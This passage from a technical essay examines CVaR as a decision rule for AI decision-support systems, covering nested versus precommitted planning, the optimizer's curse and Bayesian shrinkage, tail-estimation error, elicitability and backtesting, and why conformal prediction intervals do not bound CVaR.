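Such plans are also hard to compute. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proposed treating the current tail share as part of the agent's situation and working backward from the last decision, and claimed that this finds the best plan. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proved that this method can miss the best plan, however finely the computer divides up the possible tail shares. The method does correctly evaluate a plan fixed in advance.

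A small change to the coin toss shows the error. If heads pays a sure 50 and tails leaves a choice between B and C, planning on C gives a CVaR of 45 and planning on B gives 42.5. The backward method in effect lets the plan change in response to the opponent in CVaR's dual form. It gives a value of about 46.7, which no plan can achieve. B and C score equally at that point, so the method may recommend B. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) also describes cases in which the method's value overestimates the CVaR of the policy it recommends.

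A different method keeps track of the money earned so far. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) describes it as solving one problem for each value of the target t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed t, the best plan maximizes the average payoff after capping every payoff at t. This is the same as maximizing expected utility with a utility function that rises to t and then stays flat, so a precommitted CVaR planner behaves like an expected-utility maximizer once she has set the target. In the original coin toss, the best target is 60. After tails, B's capped average is 56 and C's is 45, so she keeps to B. Without the coin toss, the best target would have been 45, which favors C. A supporter of independence can still object that a prize the manager didn't win determines how cautious she should be.

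### Judging risk one step at a time

Nested CVaR works backward from the last decision, replacing the gamble at each stage with its CVaR. In the coin toss, B is worth 40 after tails and C is worth 45, and the calculation at the start uses those same values. The manager then plans on C and has no reason to change her mind. Coache and colleagues train their systems with nested measures of this kind.

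The drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution compounds from stage to stage. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, each round pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At β = 0.15, a single round has a CVaR of about −0.33, so nested CVaR values ten rounds at about −3.3. The ordinary CVaR of the ten-round total is about 4.9, and fewer than one run in 100,000 totals −3.3 or less. Dividing the same prospects into more stages lowers their nested CVaR, even when every added stage is favorable on average.

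The distortion is even larger when the agent repeatedly risks losing everything. If an agent has a 5% chance at each step of losing its only reward, nested CVaR at β = 0.1 treats that chance as 50%. A reward of 1 that is two steps away is then worth 0.25, although the agent has a 90% chance of getting it. On the grid, the nested agent gives up at the start and takes the loss of 2.

Haskell and colleagues report earlier criticism that nested measures are hard to interpret and justify and can be too conservative. They also cite the argument that precommitted measures are easier to specify and closer to what people mean by an acceptable final result. This favors precommitment when a reviewer has to understand the score and nobody can reopen the decision halfway through.

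There is little evidence about which version of CVaR people follow (precommitted, nested, or reapplied at each stage). Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage reward task. It fitted slightly better overall than a plain-average model, but it fitted better for only 40% of the participants. All three versions of CVaR gave equivalent results on those data.

### Gains above the tail

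CVaR also depends only on outcomes in the tail. Suppose strategy D yields 44 with probability 0.2 and 10,000 otherwise. At β = 0.2 its CVaR is 44, so the rule ranks it below C, which yields 45 for certain. Few people would give up a four-in-five chance of 10,000 to avoid a one-in-five chance of getting 1 less.

Mixing CVaR with the plain average deals with this case. Giving the average a weight of 1% raises D's score to about 124. But the mixture can still violate independence. With a weight of 0.8 on CVaR at β = 0.2, C scores 45 and B scores 43, but B scores higher once the coin toss with its prize of 1,000 is added.

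Rules of this kind can also be defended from axioms. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds on four axioms that Wang and Zitikis used to characterize expected shortfall (CVaR). Under the main one, "no reward for concentration", a bank gets no reduction in its capital requirement for combining holdings that all do badly in the same stress event. Choosing among strategies is a ranking task, and Han and colleagues point out that this axiom doesn't suit tasks such as ranking, where the scores aren't amounts that can be added together.

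Their replacement is concentration aversion. Given two portfolios whose parts have the same individual distributions, a decision maker must not prefer the one whose parts do worst at the same time. They prove that, for a fixed tail share, the measures that meet this condition are exactly those that depend only on the average and CVaR, which gives the mixed rule an axiomatic foundation.

Getting from there to pure CVaR takes three more conditions: monotonicity, translation invariance and lower semicontinuity. Lower semicontinuity means that as a model approaches the truth, it must not understate the required capital in the limit. The plain average fails this condition because a gain that grows as its probability shrinks toward zero can keep the average up. A regulator setting a bank's capital has good reason to disregard such gains, but a person choosing a strategy may have good reason to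 count them. These axioms therefore make a better case for the mixed rule than for pure CVaR.

### Counting caution twice

A concave utility function already expresses caution, so applying CVaR to its values can count the same caution twice. For a person with 1,000, log utility ranks A above B, and so does CVaR of the money payoffs at a tail share of β = 0.7. But CVaR of the log utilities at the same tail share ranks B above A, since it makes A worth a certain gain of about 51 and B about 54.

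Buchak replies that there are two kinds of caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting at least one. A concave utility function describes the first drinker, and a risk function such as Buchak's r describes the second.

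CVaR therefore counts caution twice if an analyst inferred the utilities from the person's choices between gambles, because those utilities already include her attitude to risk. If the utilities measure only how much she values each outcome, CVaR can add the attitude to risk that they leave out.

Explaining all caution by concave utility also has a well-known difficulty. Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximizer would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. Refusing the small bet at every level of wealth implies that the value of an extra dollar falls so quickly as she gets richer that even very large gains add almost no utility.

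CVaR avoids this result only with a large tail share. At β = 0.9, it refuses the $110 bet but accepts the larger bet if the prize exceeds $1,250. At β = 0.5 or below, the tail contains only the loss, so CVaR refuses both bets no matter how large the prize. Buchak's rule with p² and linear utility refuses the $110 bet and accepts the larger one if the prize exceeds $3,000. Rabin's theorem is therefore a better argument for her kind of rule than for CVaR with the small tail shares that people usually propose.

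### A hundred decisions

Caution that seems sensible in one decision can give up a lot over many. Suppose a firm chooses among A, B and C a hundred times, with independent results. The total is then roughly normally distributed, so its worst fifth averages about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean.

| Strategy | CVaR of one decision, β = 0.2 | Average total over 100 | Standard deviation of total | CVaR of total, β = 0.2 |
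|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | 7,000 | 900 | 5,740 |
| B | 40 | 5,600 | 120 | 5,432 |
| C | 45 | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |

An exact calculation gives about 5,690 for A and 5,425 for B, which keeps them in the same order. A firm that applies CVaR to each decision separately picks C every time and ends up with 4,500. Choosing A a hundred times would leave it with less than 4,500 in under 0.5% of cases. The average total grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the CVaR per decision moves toward the plain average.

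Johanna Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* builds a general argument on this effect, starting from a story told by the economist Paul Samuelson. A colleague refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson showed that these choices are inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Buchak's theory allows both choices. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, one bet scores −25 and a hundred together score 4,004.56.

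Thoma uses this apparent success to argue against the theory. People face small risks throughout their lives, so any single bet is part of a long series. Someone who plans for the whole series and sticks to the plan would accept nearly every favorable small bet, much as an expected-utility maximizer would. The theory would then no longer predict the caution it was meant to explain.

Someone who expects to decide afresh on each bet, and who knows which bet is the last, refuses them all. Yet she would pay up to $4,004.56 beforehand to commit herself to taking them. A defender of Buchak can answer that people are free to consider their decisions one at a time or together. Thoma replies that the same attitude to risk then permits almost any behavior and so gives little guidance.

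CVaR has the same difficulty. An AI system that applies β = 0.2 to each order recommends C, but one that applies it to the total of a hundred orders recommends A. Whoever sets the tail share also has to say which period or group of decisions it covers.

The repetition argument depends on the results being independent. If all hundred decisions succeed or fail together, A's total is 10,000 or −20,000 and its CVaR is −5,000, so C ranks first again. Even a correlation of 0.1 between decisions changes the ranking. If the total is still roughly normal, A's CVaR drops to about 2,840 and B's to about 5,050, which puts B first and A last. Decisions that rely on one AI system can easily be correlated, because a mistaken assumption about demand would affect every order.

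The firm must also survive long enough to benefit from the average. A firm with 150 in reserve has a 10% chance of going bankrupt in the first round of A, in which case it never reaches the other ninety-nine rounds.

Some choices aren't part of a long run of similar choices. Thoma limits her conclusion to small stakes, and a decision such as whether to sell a company can outweigh all its owner's other decisions. The problem remains even if an AI service gives the same advice to a hundred firms. Their combined result may be steady, but a firm that takes A once and loses 200 doesn't share in the others' gains.

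## Errors in the predicted utilities

The arguments about independence and repetition assume that the predicted distributions are correct, but an AI system has to estimate them. Even if its estimates are right on average, choosing the strategy with the highest score tends to select one whose score is too high. This happens under both expected utility and CVaR, and it can be worse under CVaR because data are scarcest in the tail.

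### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten strategies are all truly worth 50, and an AI system estimates the value of each with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates is on average about 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the recommended strategy has an average estimated value of about 81 but a true value of 50. The highest estimate averages about 67 with three strategies and about 91 with thirty. Asking the system for more strategies therefore makes the highest estimate less trustworthy, even if each estimate is as accurate as before.

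The name "optimizer's curse" comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The overestimate is smaller when the strategies' true values differ, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best strategy. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that with three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation. For strategies truly worth 30, 50 and 70, and an error standard deviation of 20, the overestimate is about 11, and the rule picks the best strategy 73% of the time. Doubling the gaps reduces the overestimate to about 4.

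If all the estimates are equally reliable, the strategy with the highest one is still the most promising. The harm comes when the manager relies on the figure of 81, for example to set a budget or to justify giving up a safe 60. If some estimates are less reliable than others, the curse also biases the choice toward uncertain strategies, because a very uncertain estimate is the most likely to be highest by luck.

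### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a view of what strategies of this kind are usually worth, and pulls each estimate toward the prior mean:

adjusted value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values among such strategies, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. If past strategies averaged 50 with τ = 10, an estimate of 81 with σ = 20 has a weight of w = 0.2, so the adjusted estimate is about 56.

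Shrinking can also change the ranking. An estimate of 90 with a σ of 30 shrinks to 54, while an estimate of 65 with a σ of 5 shrinks only to 62, so the second strategy ranks first. The selection rule is still to maximize expected utility. If the prior is right, the chosen strategy's adjusted value is correct on average, however many strategies were compared. The optimizer's curse is therefore not by itself a reason to replace expected utility with CVaR.

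The weak point is the prior. The ten strategies in the example are equally good, so their true τ is 0, and an analyst who assumes τ is 10 still overrates the winner by about 6. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper, both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which learns the prior from the estimates themselves. If ten estimates vary no more than their errors alone would explain, the method estimates a τ near 0 and pulls them almost all the way to their common average.

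*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tests a newer shrinkage method in simulations and on real data at Meta. It reports less bias and more accurate intervals than existing methods, even when the method's assumptions were substantially wrong. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing which projects to fund, objects that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. This objection is strong when an AI system proposes something nobody has tried, but weaker when a retailer has years of past orders to learn from.

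### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the model

Whether CVaR protects against unreliable estimates depends on which kinds of uncertainty the predicted distribution includes. A retailer's monthly profit in its home market might vary around a known average of 60 with a standard deviation of 30. This variation is outcome uncertainty, and more records won't reduce it. In a new market, the retailer doesn't know the average either, and a trial could reduce this model uncertainty.

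Suppose the system estimates an average of 70 for the new market. The monthly variation is 30, the same as in the home market, and the error in the estimated average is 40. For a normal distribution and a tail share of 0.2, CVaR is the average minus 1.4 standard deviations. If the system predicts only the monthly variation, the home market has a CVaR of 18 and the new market has 28, so a retailer following the CVaR rule would choose the market it knows least about. If the system includes both kinds of uncertainty, the new market's standard deviation rises to 50 and its CVaR drops to 0, so the retailer would choose the home market. One way to include model uncertainty is to train several models on different samples of the data and pool their predictions.

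Expected utility with a concave utility function also lowers the new market's score more when the distribution is wider. Ranking by the plain average puts the new market first either way.

However, widening the distribution doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. If each of the ten strategies worth 50 has outcomes with a standard deviation of 30, each has a true CVaR of 8.

| How the system predicts | Winner's average CVaR, β = 0.2 |
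|---|---|
| Outcome uncertainty only | 39 |
| Outcome and model uncertainty | 30 |
| Both, with estimates shrunk as above (τ = 10) | 12 |
| True value | 8 |

A manager can safely read the 39 as a cautious estimate of the average result, which is 50, but she will be badly wrong if she reads it as the result to expect in the worst fifth of cases.

CVaR also combines the two kinds of uncertainty into one number, although they call for different responses. If the new market scores badly because nobody knows it well, a reviewer might run a trial, but a trial won't help if the market scores badly because its results vary a lot.

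### Ten outcomes in the tail

If an AI system simulates 200 outcomes for a strategy and β is 0.05, the tail contains ten of them. For normally distributed outcomes with a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is about 2 for the average and about 5 for the CVaR. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that the effective sample size for CVaR is the number of outcomes times β. It also reports that no method for choosing from a finite list of options can improve on the resulting error rate by more than a constant factor.

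Rare disasters make errors in the estimated CVaR much worse. Suppose a strategy loses 2,000 with probability 1 in 200 and otherwise pays 100. Its average is 89.5 and its CVaR at β = 0.05 is −110. A run of 200 simulations has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, in which case both estimates are 100. The average is then too high by about 10, and the CVaR by 210. If the system compares ten such strategies, there is a 99% chance that at least one shows no disaster. In that case, the CVaR rule will recommend a strategy that appears to have no risk of loss.

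A system could run a million simulations instead and nearly eliminate this sampling error. But if it built its simulator from 200 real months, the simulations still depend on what happened in about ten bad months.

One response is to replace the estimated CVaR with a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives such bounds for samples from an approximate distribution whose difference from the true one has a known limit. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) applies similar bounds to systems that plan while they act. Both generalize an earlier bound by Thomas and Learned-Miller, which uses only samples from the true distribution and limits how far the observed distribution can be from it.

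With 200 samples and 95% confidence, that limit is about 0.087, so up to 8.7% of the true probability could lie on worse outcomes than the sample suggests. For β = 0.05 this is more than the whole tail, so the bound is the worst outcome that anyone considers possible. The bound becomes more informative only above about 600 samples. Guarantees that make no assumptions about the shape of the tail need far more data than is available for most business decisions.

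### Portfolios that looked safe

*Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn, 2009) measured how much harm these errors do when a computer searches for the lowest-risk choice. Lim and colleagues built artificial markets from 25 years of data on five stock indices, so they knew the true risk of every portfolio. A simulated investor saw 50, 200 or 400 months of returns and chose the portfolio with the best CVaR in that sample. They compared the CVaR the investor had calculated with the portfolio's true CVaR, and repeated the test 50 times in each setting.

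The table shows the ranges of tail losses, as a share of the investment, for 50 months of data. Losses can exceed 100% because the portfolios may include short positions, which are bets that an index will fall. In the second and third markets, a shared shock hits every index in about one month in twenty.

| Market | Tail loss the investor calculated | True tail loss | True tail loss, minimum-variance portfolio |
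|---|---|---|---|
| Normal returns | 1.7–3.8% | 4.7–7.2% | 4.7–5.6% |
| Shocks with an exponential tail | 1.9–47.1% | 22.0–111.2% | 23.0–23.9% |
| Shocks with a heavier, power-law tail | 2.6–6.9% | 10.4–27.6% | 9.9–21.5% |

In the normal market, even the highest calculated loss was below the lowest true loss. Lim and colleagues also estimated the CVaR of randomly chosen portfolios, to separate the effect of searching for the best portfolio from ordinary sampling error. Those estimates were only slightly too optimistic, so most of the gap came from picking the portfolio that looked best.

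With 50 months of data, minimizing variance was more reliable than minimizing CVaR, even for an investor who cared only about CVaR. With 400 months, the reverse was true in the market with the heaviest tail, where the minimum-CVaR portfolios had true tail losses of 9.9–11.8%, compared with 9.8–15.8% for the minimum-variance portfolios. Few investors could benefit from this, because they rarely use data more than five years old. The published version, *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), again concludes that optimization magnifies the estimation errors.

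Chance errors can affect the result much more in a search over every possible mix of five indices than in a choice among three or ten fixed strategies. The study is therefore better evidence about AI systems that construct a plan, such as a budget across fifty products, than about systems that rank a short list.

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, prove that if position sizes are unlimited and one asset beats the others throughout a sample, no coherent risk measure has a best portfolio on that sample. Betting on the winner and against the losers looks like a free gain, so a larger bet always looks better. One asset can beat the others throughout a sample by chance, even when the sample is large. A cap on each position stops the bet from growing without limit.

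*Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (El Karoui, Lim and Vahn, 2011) proposes penalizing portfolios whose estimated return and risk are unreliable. In the paper's simulations, the penalty brought results closer to the true optimum on average and made them vary less.

### Checking a CVaR forecast against outcomes

Forecasters usually compare point forecasts by averaging a score, such as the squared error, over many cases. The score has to match the quantity being forecast, such as the average or the median. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price by a "statistician", who always gave the true average, and a "pessimist", who always gave 0.05. The statistician had the lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97).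 Forecasting the average minimizes the expected squared error, while forecasting the median, which was much lower here, minimizes the expected absolute error.

A quantity is elicitable if some scoring function has its lowest expected score only when the forecast equals the true value. Averages and quantiles are elicitable, so an auditor can use such scores to rank competing forecasts of average utility or of VaR, which is a quantile. Gneiting proved that CVaR is not elicitable.

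*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains why CVaR is not elicitable, meaning that no score always makes the true CVaR the best forecast. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, every mixture of them must have that value too. Strategy C, which pays 45 for certain, has a CVaR of 45. At β = 0.2, a version of strategy B that pays 65 with probability 0.9 and 25 with probability 0.1 also has a CVaR of 45. If a fair coin decides which of the two a firm gets, the worst fifth of cases contains the 5% that pay 25 and another 15% that pay 45, so the CVaR is 40. A score that made 45 the best forecast for each strategy would also make 45 the best forecast for the coin toss, because the expected score there is the average of the other two. No score can therefore make the true CVaR the best forecast in all three cases.

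The problem goes away if the forecaster also reports the VaR. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula helps to explain why. For a VaR forecast v and an outcome u, let

z = v − (1/β) × (the shortfall of u below v)

The average of z is highest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals the true CVaR. A suitable score therefore favors a high z and a CVaR forecast c that matches the average of z. Coache and colleagues use a score that can be rewritten for utilities as

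ln(M − c) + (c − z) / (M − c)

where M is any number above the highest possible utility, and lower scores are better. For strategy A at β = 0.2, with M = 200, the expected scores are:

| VaR forecast | CVaR forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −50 (both correct) | 5.52 |
| 100 | 20 | 5.58 |
| 100 | −150 | 5.57 |
| 60 | −50 | 5.60 |

Coache and colleagues use the score to train a system that makes a series of decisions. One neural network learns the VaR and another learns the gap between VaR and CVaR, so they don't have to run extra simulations from every situation the system encounters.

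### Auditing a decision-support system

An auditor can check whether a system's forecasts are acceptable or whether they are better than another system's. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, call the first check a traditional backtest and the second a comparative one. For CVaR, a traditional backtest checks that outcomes fall below the forecast VaR in a β share of cases, and that the outcomes in those cases average to the forecast CVaR.

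Passing a traditional backtest is weak evidence, because a system passes unless the test detects an error. For example, if an audit of 100 decisions at β = 0.05 fails a system when ten or more outcomes fall below the VaR, a system whose outcomes fall below its VaR twice as often as it claims would still pass 45% of the time. Nolde and Ziegel recommend adding comparative backtests, which can reverse the burden of proof by requiring a new system to forecast better than an established one.

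A comparative backtest needs both CVaR and VaR estimates because, according to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), CVaR estimates can be compared only together with VaR estimates. If a system records just "CVaR: −50" next to each recommendation, an auditor can't properly rank that system against a rival.

Some traditional backtests don't need the VaR. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) develops regression tests partly because bank regulators receive CVaR forecasts without the extra information that other tests need. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) uses the sizes of tail losses to accumulate evidence that a forecaster is understating risk. Under its assumptions, an auditor can check after every outcome and stop at any time without exceeding the chosen rate of false alarms. However,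 the evidence builds up more slowly without the VaR.

The safest record contains the full predicted distribution for every strategy the system considered, saved before the outcome is known. It also includes β, the recommendation, the strategy the manager adopted and the result. An auditor can use this record to calculate the VaR and CVaR and to see how many strategies the recommended one was chosen from.

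A system can pass an audit of all its forecasts and still mislead the people who follow its advice. In the earlier example of ten strategies worth 50, suppose the estimates are unshrunk and the predictions include both kinds of uncertainty. Across all ten strategies, outcomes fall below the forecast 5% VaR in 5% of cases, as they should. For the recommended strategy, they do so in about 19% of cases. An auditor therefore has to test the recommended strategies separately.

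## Conformal calibration and what it leaves out of the tail

An audit can show that a system's past intervals were too narrow. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of record to correct the next interval. It works with any model, however poor, and adjusts the model's intervals until they contain the true outcome in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The guarantee doesn't require outcomes to follow any particular distribution. But it doesn't limit how bad outcomes can be in the other 10% of cases, and a CVaR with a small tail share can depend almost entirely on those outcomes.

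### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction. For a retailer whose AI system predicts monthly profit, the steps are:

1. Train the model on some of the past months and keep n other months as calibration cases.
2. Choose a score for how badly a prediction fits an outcome, such as the absolute error.
3. Calculate this score for every calibration case and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
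4. Find the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted miscoverage.
5. For a new month, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than that one.

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the interval extends on each side of the prediction by the 18th smallest error, since 0.9 × 20 = 18. If that error is 35 and the model predicts a profit of 60, the interval runs from 25 to 95.

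A 90% guarantee needs at least nine calibration cases, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. With only eight cases, the threshold for a 90% guarantee would be the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the set must include every possible outcome, which makes it useless.

The same steps work for categories. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* uses the example of a doctor and a model that classifies skin conditions. The score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave the true condition, and the prediction set is a list of conditions.

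### Conformalized quantile regression

Using the absolute error gives every month an interval of the same width, even if December's profits vary far more than February's. Conformalized quantile regression starts instead from a model that predicts a lower and an upper quantile for each case, such as the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles. For the 0.05-quantile, training penalizes each unit by which the outcome falls below the prediction 19 times as heavily as each unit by which it lands above. This pushes the prediction down until only about 5% of the training outcomes are lower.

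The two quantiles form a raw interval, which may fit new data badly. The calibration score is the distance by which the outcome falls outside that interval, or minus the distance to the nearer end if the outcome is inside:

score = the larger of (lower end − outcome) and (outcome − upper end)

For a raw interval of 40 to 80, an outcome of 95 scores 15, an outcome of 33 scores 7, and an outcome of 70 scores −10.

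With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the correction is again the 18th smallest score. If that score is 10, the method moves each end outward by 10, so a raw interval of 30 to 90 becomes 20 to 100, and one of 55 to 65 becomes 45 to 75. If the score is negative, the raw intervals were too wide and the method shrinks them.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. Independent draws from an unchanging source are exchangeable.

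If no two of the 20 scores (19 from calibration and one from the new case) are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, because the order carries no information. It is therefore among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, or 90%. In that case, at most 17 calibration scores are below it, so it can't exceed the 18th smallest calibration score, and the new outcome is inside the interval. Ties can only raise the probability that the outcome is inside.

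This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A bad model has large scores and therefore wide intervals, but the coverage is the same. The training data can even come from a different source, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable.

### What 90% coverage does not promise

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the retailer might have drawn. Intervals based on one set of 19 cases could cover more or less than that in the long run, with about an 8% chance of covering less than 80%. With 999 calibration cases, the long-run coverage is typically within about one percentage point of 90%.

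The coverage guarantee is an average over new cases. If nine tenths of a retailer's forecasts are for its home market, the intervals could cover 95% of outcomes there and only 45% in a new market, and overall coverage would still be 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that some applied papers wrongly describe such intervals as "personalized". No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the distribution. Some methods guarantee it for groups chosen in advance, such as each market, but they need more data. The average guarantee also doesn't carry over to the strategy that a selection rule picks from a list.

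Conformal prediction also assumes that each case has one true outcome. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, point out that this assumption fails when reviewers give the same research paper different scores. They use a variant that calibrates on several scores for each paper. It guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% at α = 0.1, although in practice coverage is often close to 1 − α. A company would face the same problem if its managers disagreed about whether past campaigns had succeeded.

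Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If a new competitor opens next door, errors may be much larger this year than last, and the calibration data would contain no sign of it. One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new conditions, but this requires some knowledge of how conditions have changed.

### Adaptive methods

Adaptive methods adjust the intervals as results come in. The best known is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. It keeps a working value of α and updates it after each outcome:

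new working α = old working α + γ × (target α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working α by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine hits.

When the working α reaches zero or less, the interval includes every outcome and can't miss, so the working α never falls far below zero. If the working α starts at 0.1, the number of misses in the first T cases is therefore at most T/10 plus about 11. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent to defeat the method. After 1,000 cases, the miss rate is at most about 11%.

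The coverage guarantee of adaptive conformal inference is weak over short periods. A retailer that orders once a month could see its first twelve intervals all miss without violating the guarantee. A larger step size corrects faster but makes the intervals vary more. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over time, so a useless method could meet a 90% target by including every outcome nine times in ten and no outcome the tenth time. Like split conformal prediction, adaptive conformal inference counts misses without measuring how large they are.

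### Why an interval does not determine CVaR

In the earlier example with 19 calibration cases, the correction would be 10 whether the largest score was 11 or 1,100. The procedure discards the size of the worst error, which a tail average depends on.

Some systems, such as TRUST-ESD, calculate CVaR from outcomes sampled within a conformal interval. If outcomes are spread uniformly over 20 to 100, the worst tenth lies between 20 and 28 and averages 24. Suppose instead that 90% of outcomes lie uniformly in the interval, 5% lie above it, and 5% are losses of 300. Half of the worst tenth then consists of losses of 300, and the other half consists of the lowest outcomes in the interval, which average about 22. The true CVaR is (−300 + 22)/2, or about −139.

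| True outcomes | Coverage of 20 to 100 | CVaR, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All uniform in the interval | 100% | 24 |
| 90% uniform in the interval, 10% above | 90% | 24 |
| 90% uniform in the interval, 5% above, 5% at −300 | 90% | −139 |
| 90% uniform in the interval, 5% above, 5% at −3,000 | 90% | −1,489 |
| 90% uniform in the interval, 10% at −300 | 90% | −300 |

An auditor who checked only coverage would pass the interval in every row. A set with 90% coverage can certify a VaR but not a CVaR, so this is consistent with the link Simeone proves between prediction sets and risk.

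Under uniform sampling, CVaR is just a function of the interval's midpoint and width:

CVaR = midpoint − (1 − β) × width / 2

For a uniform distribution from 20 to 100 and β = 0.1, the CVaR is 60 − 0.9 × 40 = 24. Estimating it from thousands of samples only adds random noise, because it can be calculated directly from the two ends. At this β, the CVaR equals the lower end plus a twentieth of the width, so ranking strategies by CVaR is close to ranking them by their lower ends. Assuming a different shape only changes the formula. If 20 to 100 is the central 90% of a normal distribution, the CVaR is about 17, but neither figure shows whether a loss of 300 is possible.

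A limit on possible losses helps bound the average of the worst outcomes if the coverage is high enough. Suppose that a 99% interval has a lower end of 0, the coverage holds for the strategy being considered, and the firm can't lose more than 300. Then at most 1% of outcomes are below 0, so the worst tenth averages at least (0.01 × −300 + 0.09 × 0) / 0.1 = −30.

### Conformal predictive distributions

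A conformal predictive distribution supplies the probabilities inside the interval. The simplest version adds each signed error from the calibration cases (outcome minus prediction) to the new prediction. Nineteen errors give nineteen values, which divide the possible outcomes into twenty slots. By the same argument about ranks, the new outcome has a 5% probability of falling in each slot. This again assumes exchangeability, and the probabilities are again averages over cases.

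This is much more useful than a single interval for calculating an expected utility or a VaR, but the lowest slot has no lower limit. Suppose the prediction is 60 and the two lowest errors are −80 and −45, so the lowest values are −20 and 15. The worst tenth consists of the slot below −20 and the slot from −20 to 15. If the firm can't lose more than 300, its CVaR could be anywhere from −160 to about −3. With 199 calibration cases, the open slot would make up only a twentieth of the tail instead of half, but the method would still require a limit on losses from another source.

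### Controlling an average loss

Conformal risk control sets a single parameter, such as the size of an order or the threshold at which a model raises an alarm, so that the average loss stays within a chosen limit. It uses the size of each loss, not just the number of misses, and it doesn't produce an interval. Higher losses are worse here, and so is a higher CVaR of losses.

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, set out the rule for a dial λ that raises the loss as it turns up. The method takes in the loss that each of n calibration cases would have had at every setting, and a bound B on the worst possible loss. It then chooses the highest setting at which

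(B + the sum of the n calibration losses) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit

B is the loss in an imaginary extra case with the worst possible result. If the cases are exchangeable, the losses never fall as λ rises, and the loss at the lowest λ is within the limit, then the expected loss in the next case is within the limit. Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.

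Suppose a retailer's losses are proportional to its order. Over 19 past months, full orders would have lost 400 in total, counting profitable months as zero. The most a full order could lose in any month is 200. At a fraction λ of a full order, the formula gives (400λ + 200λ)/20 = 30λ. If the limit on the average loss is 12, the retailer can order up to 40% of the full amount.

The guarantee covers only the loss the user chose to control. Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks tumors in colonoscopy images, where the loss was the share of tumor pixels the model missed. The standard procedure kept misses within a 1% limit but labeled up to 80% of healthy pixels as tumor. Building the calibration step into training lowered this false positive rate by 23–42% on average across the three limits they tried.

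### From the average loss to CVaR

Yeh and colleagues extend the method to CVaR through Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For losses, the CVaR is the formula's lowest value over all t, so any fixed t gives a figure at least as high. The method therefore replaces every loss L with

t + (1/β) × (the excess of L over t)

and keeps the average of these new losses within the limit. The user must choose t without looking at the calibration data. A poor choice makes the result more cautious but doesn't break the guarantee.

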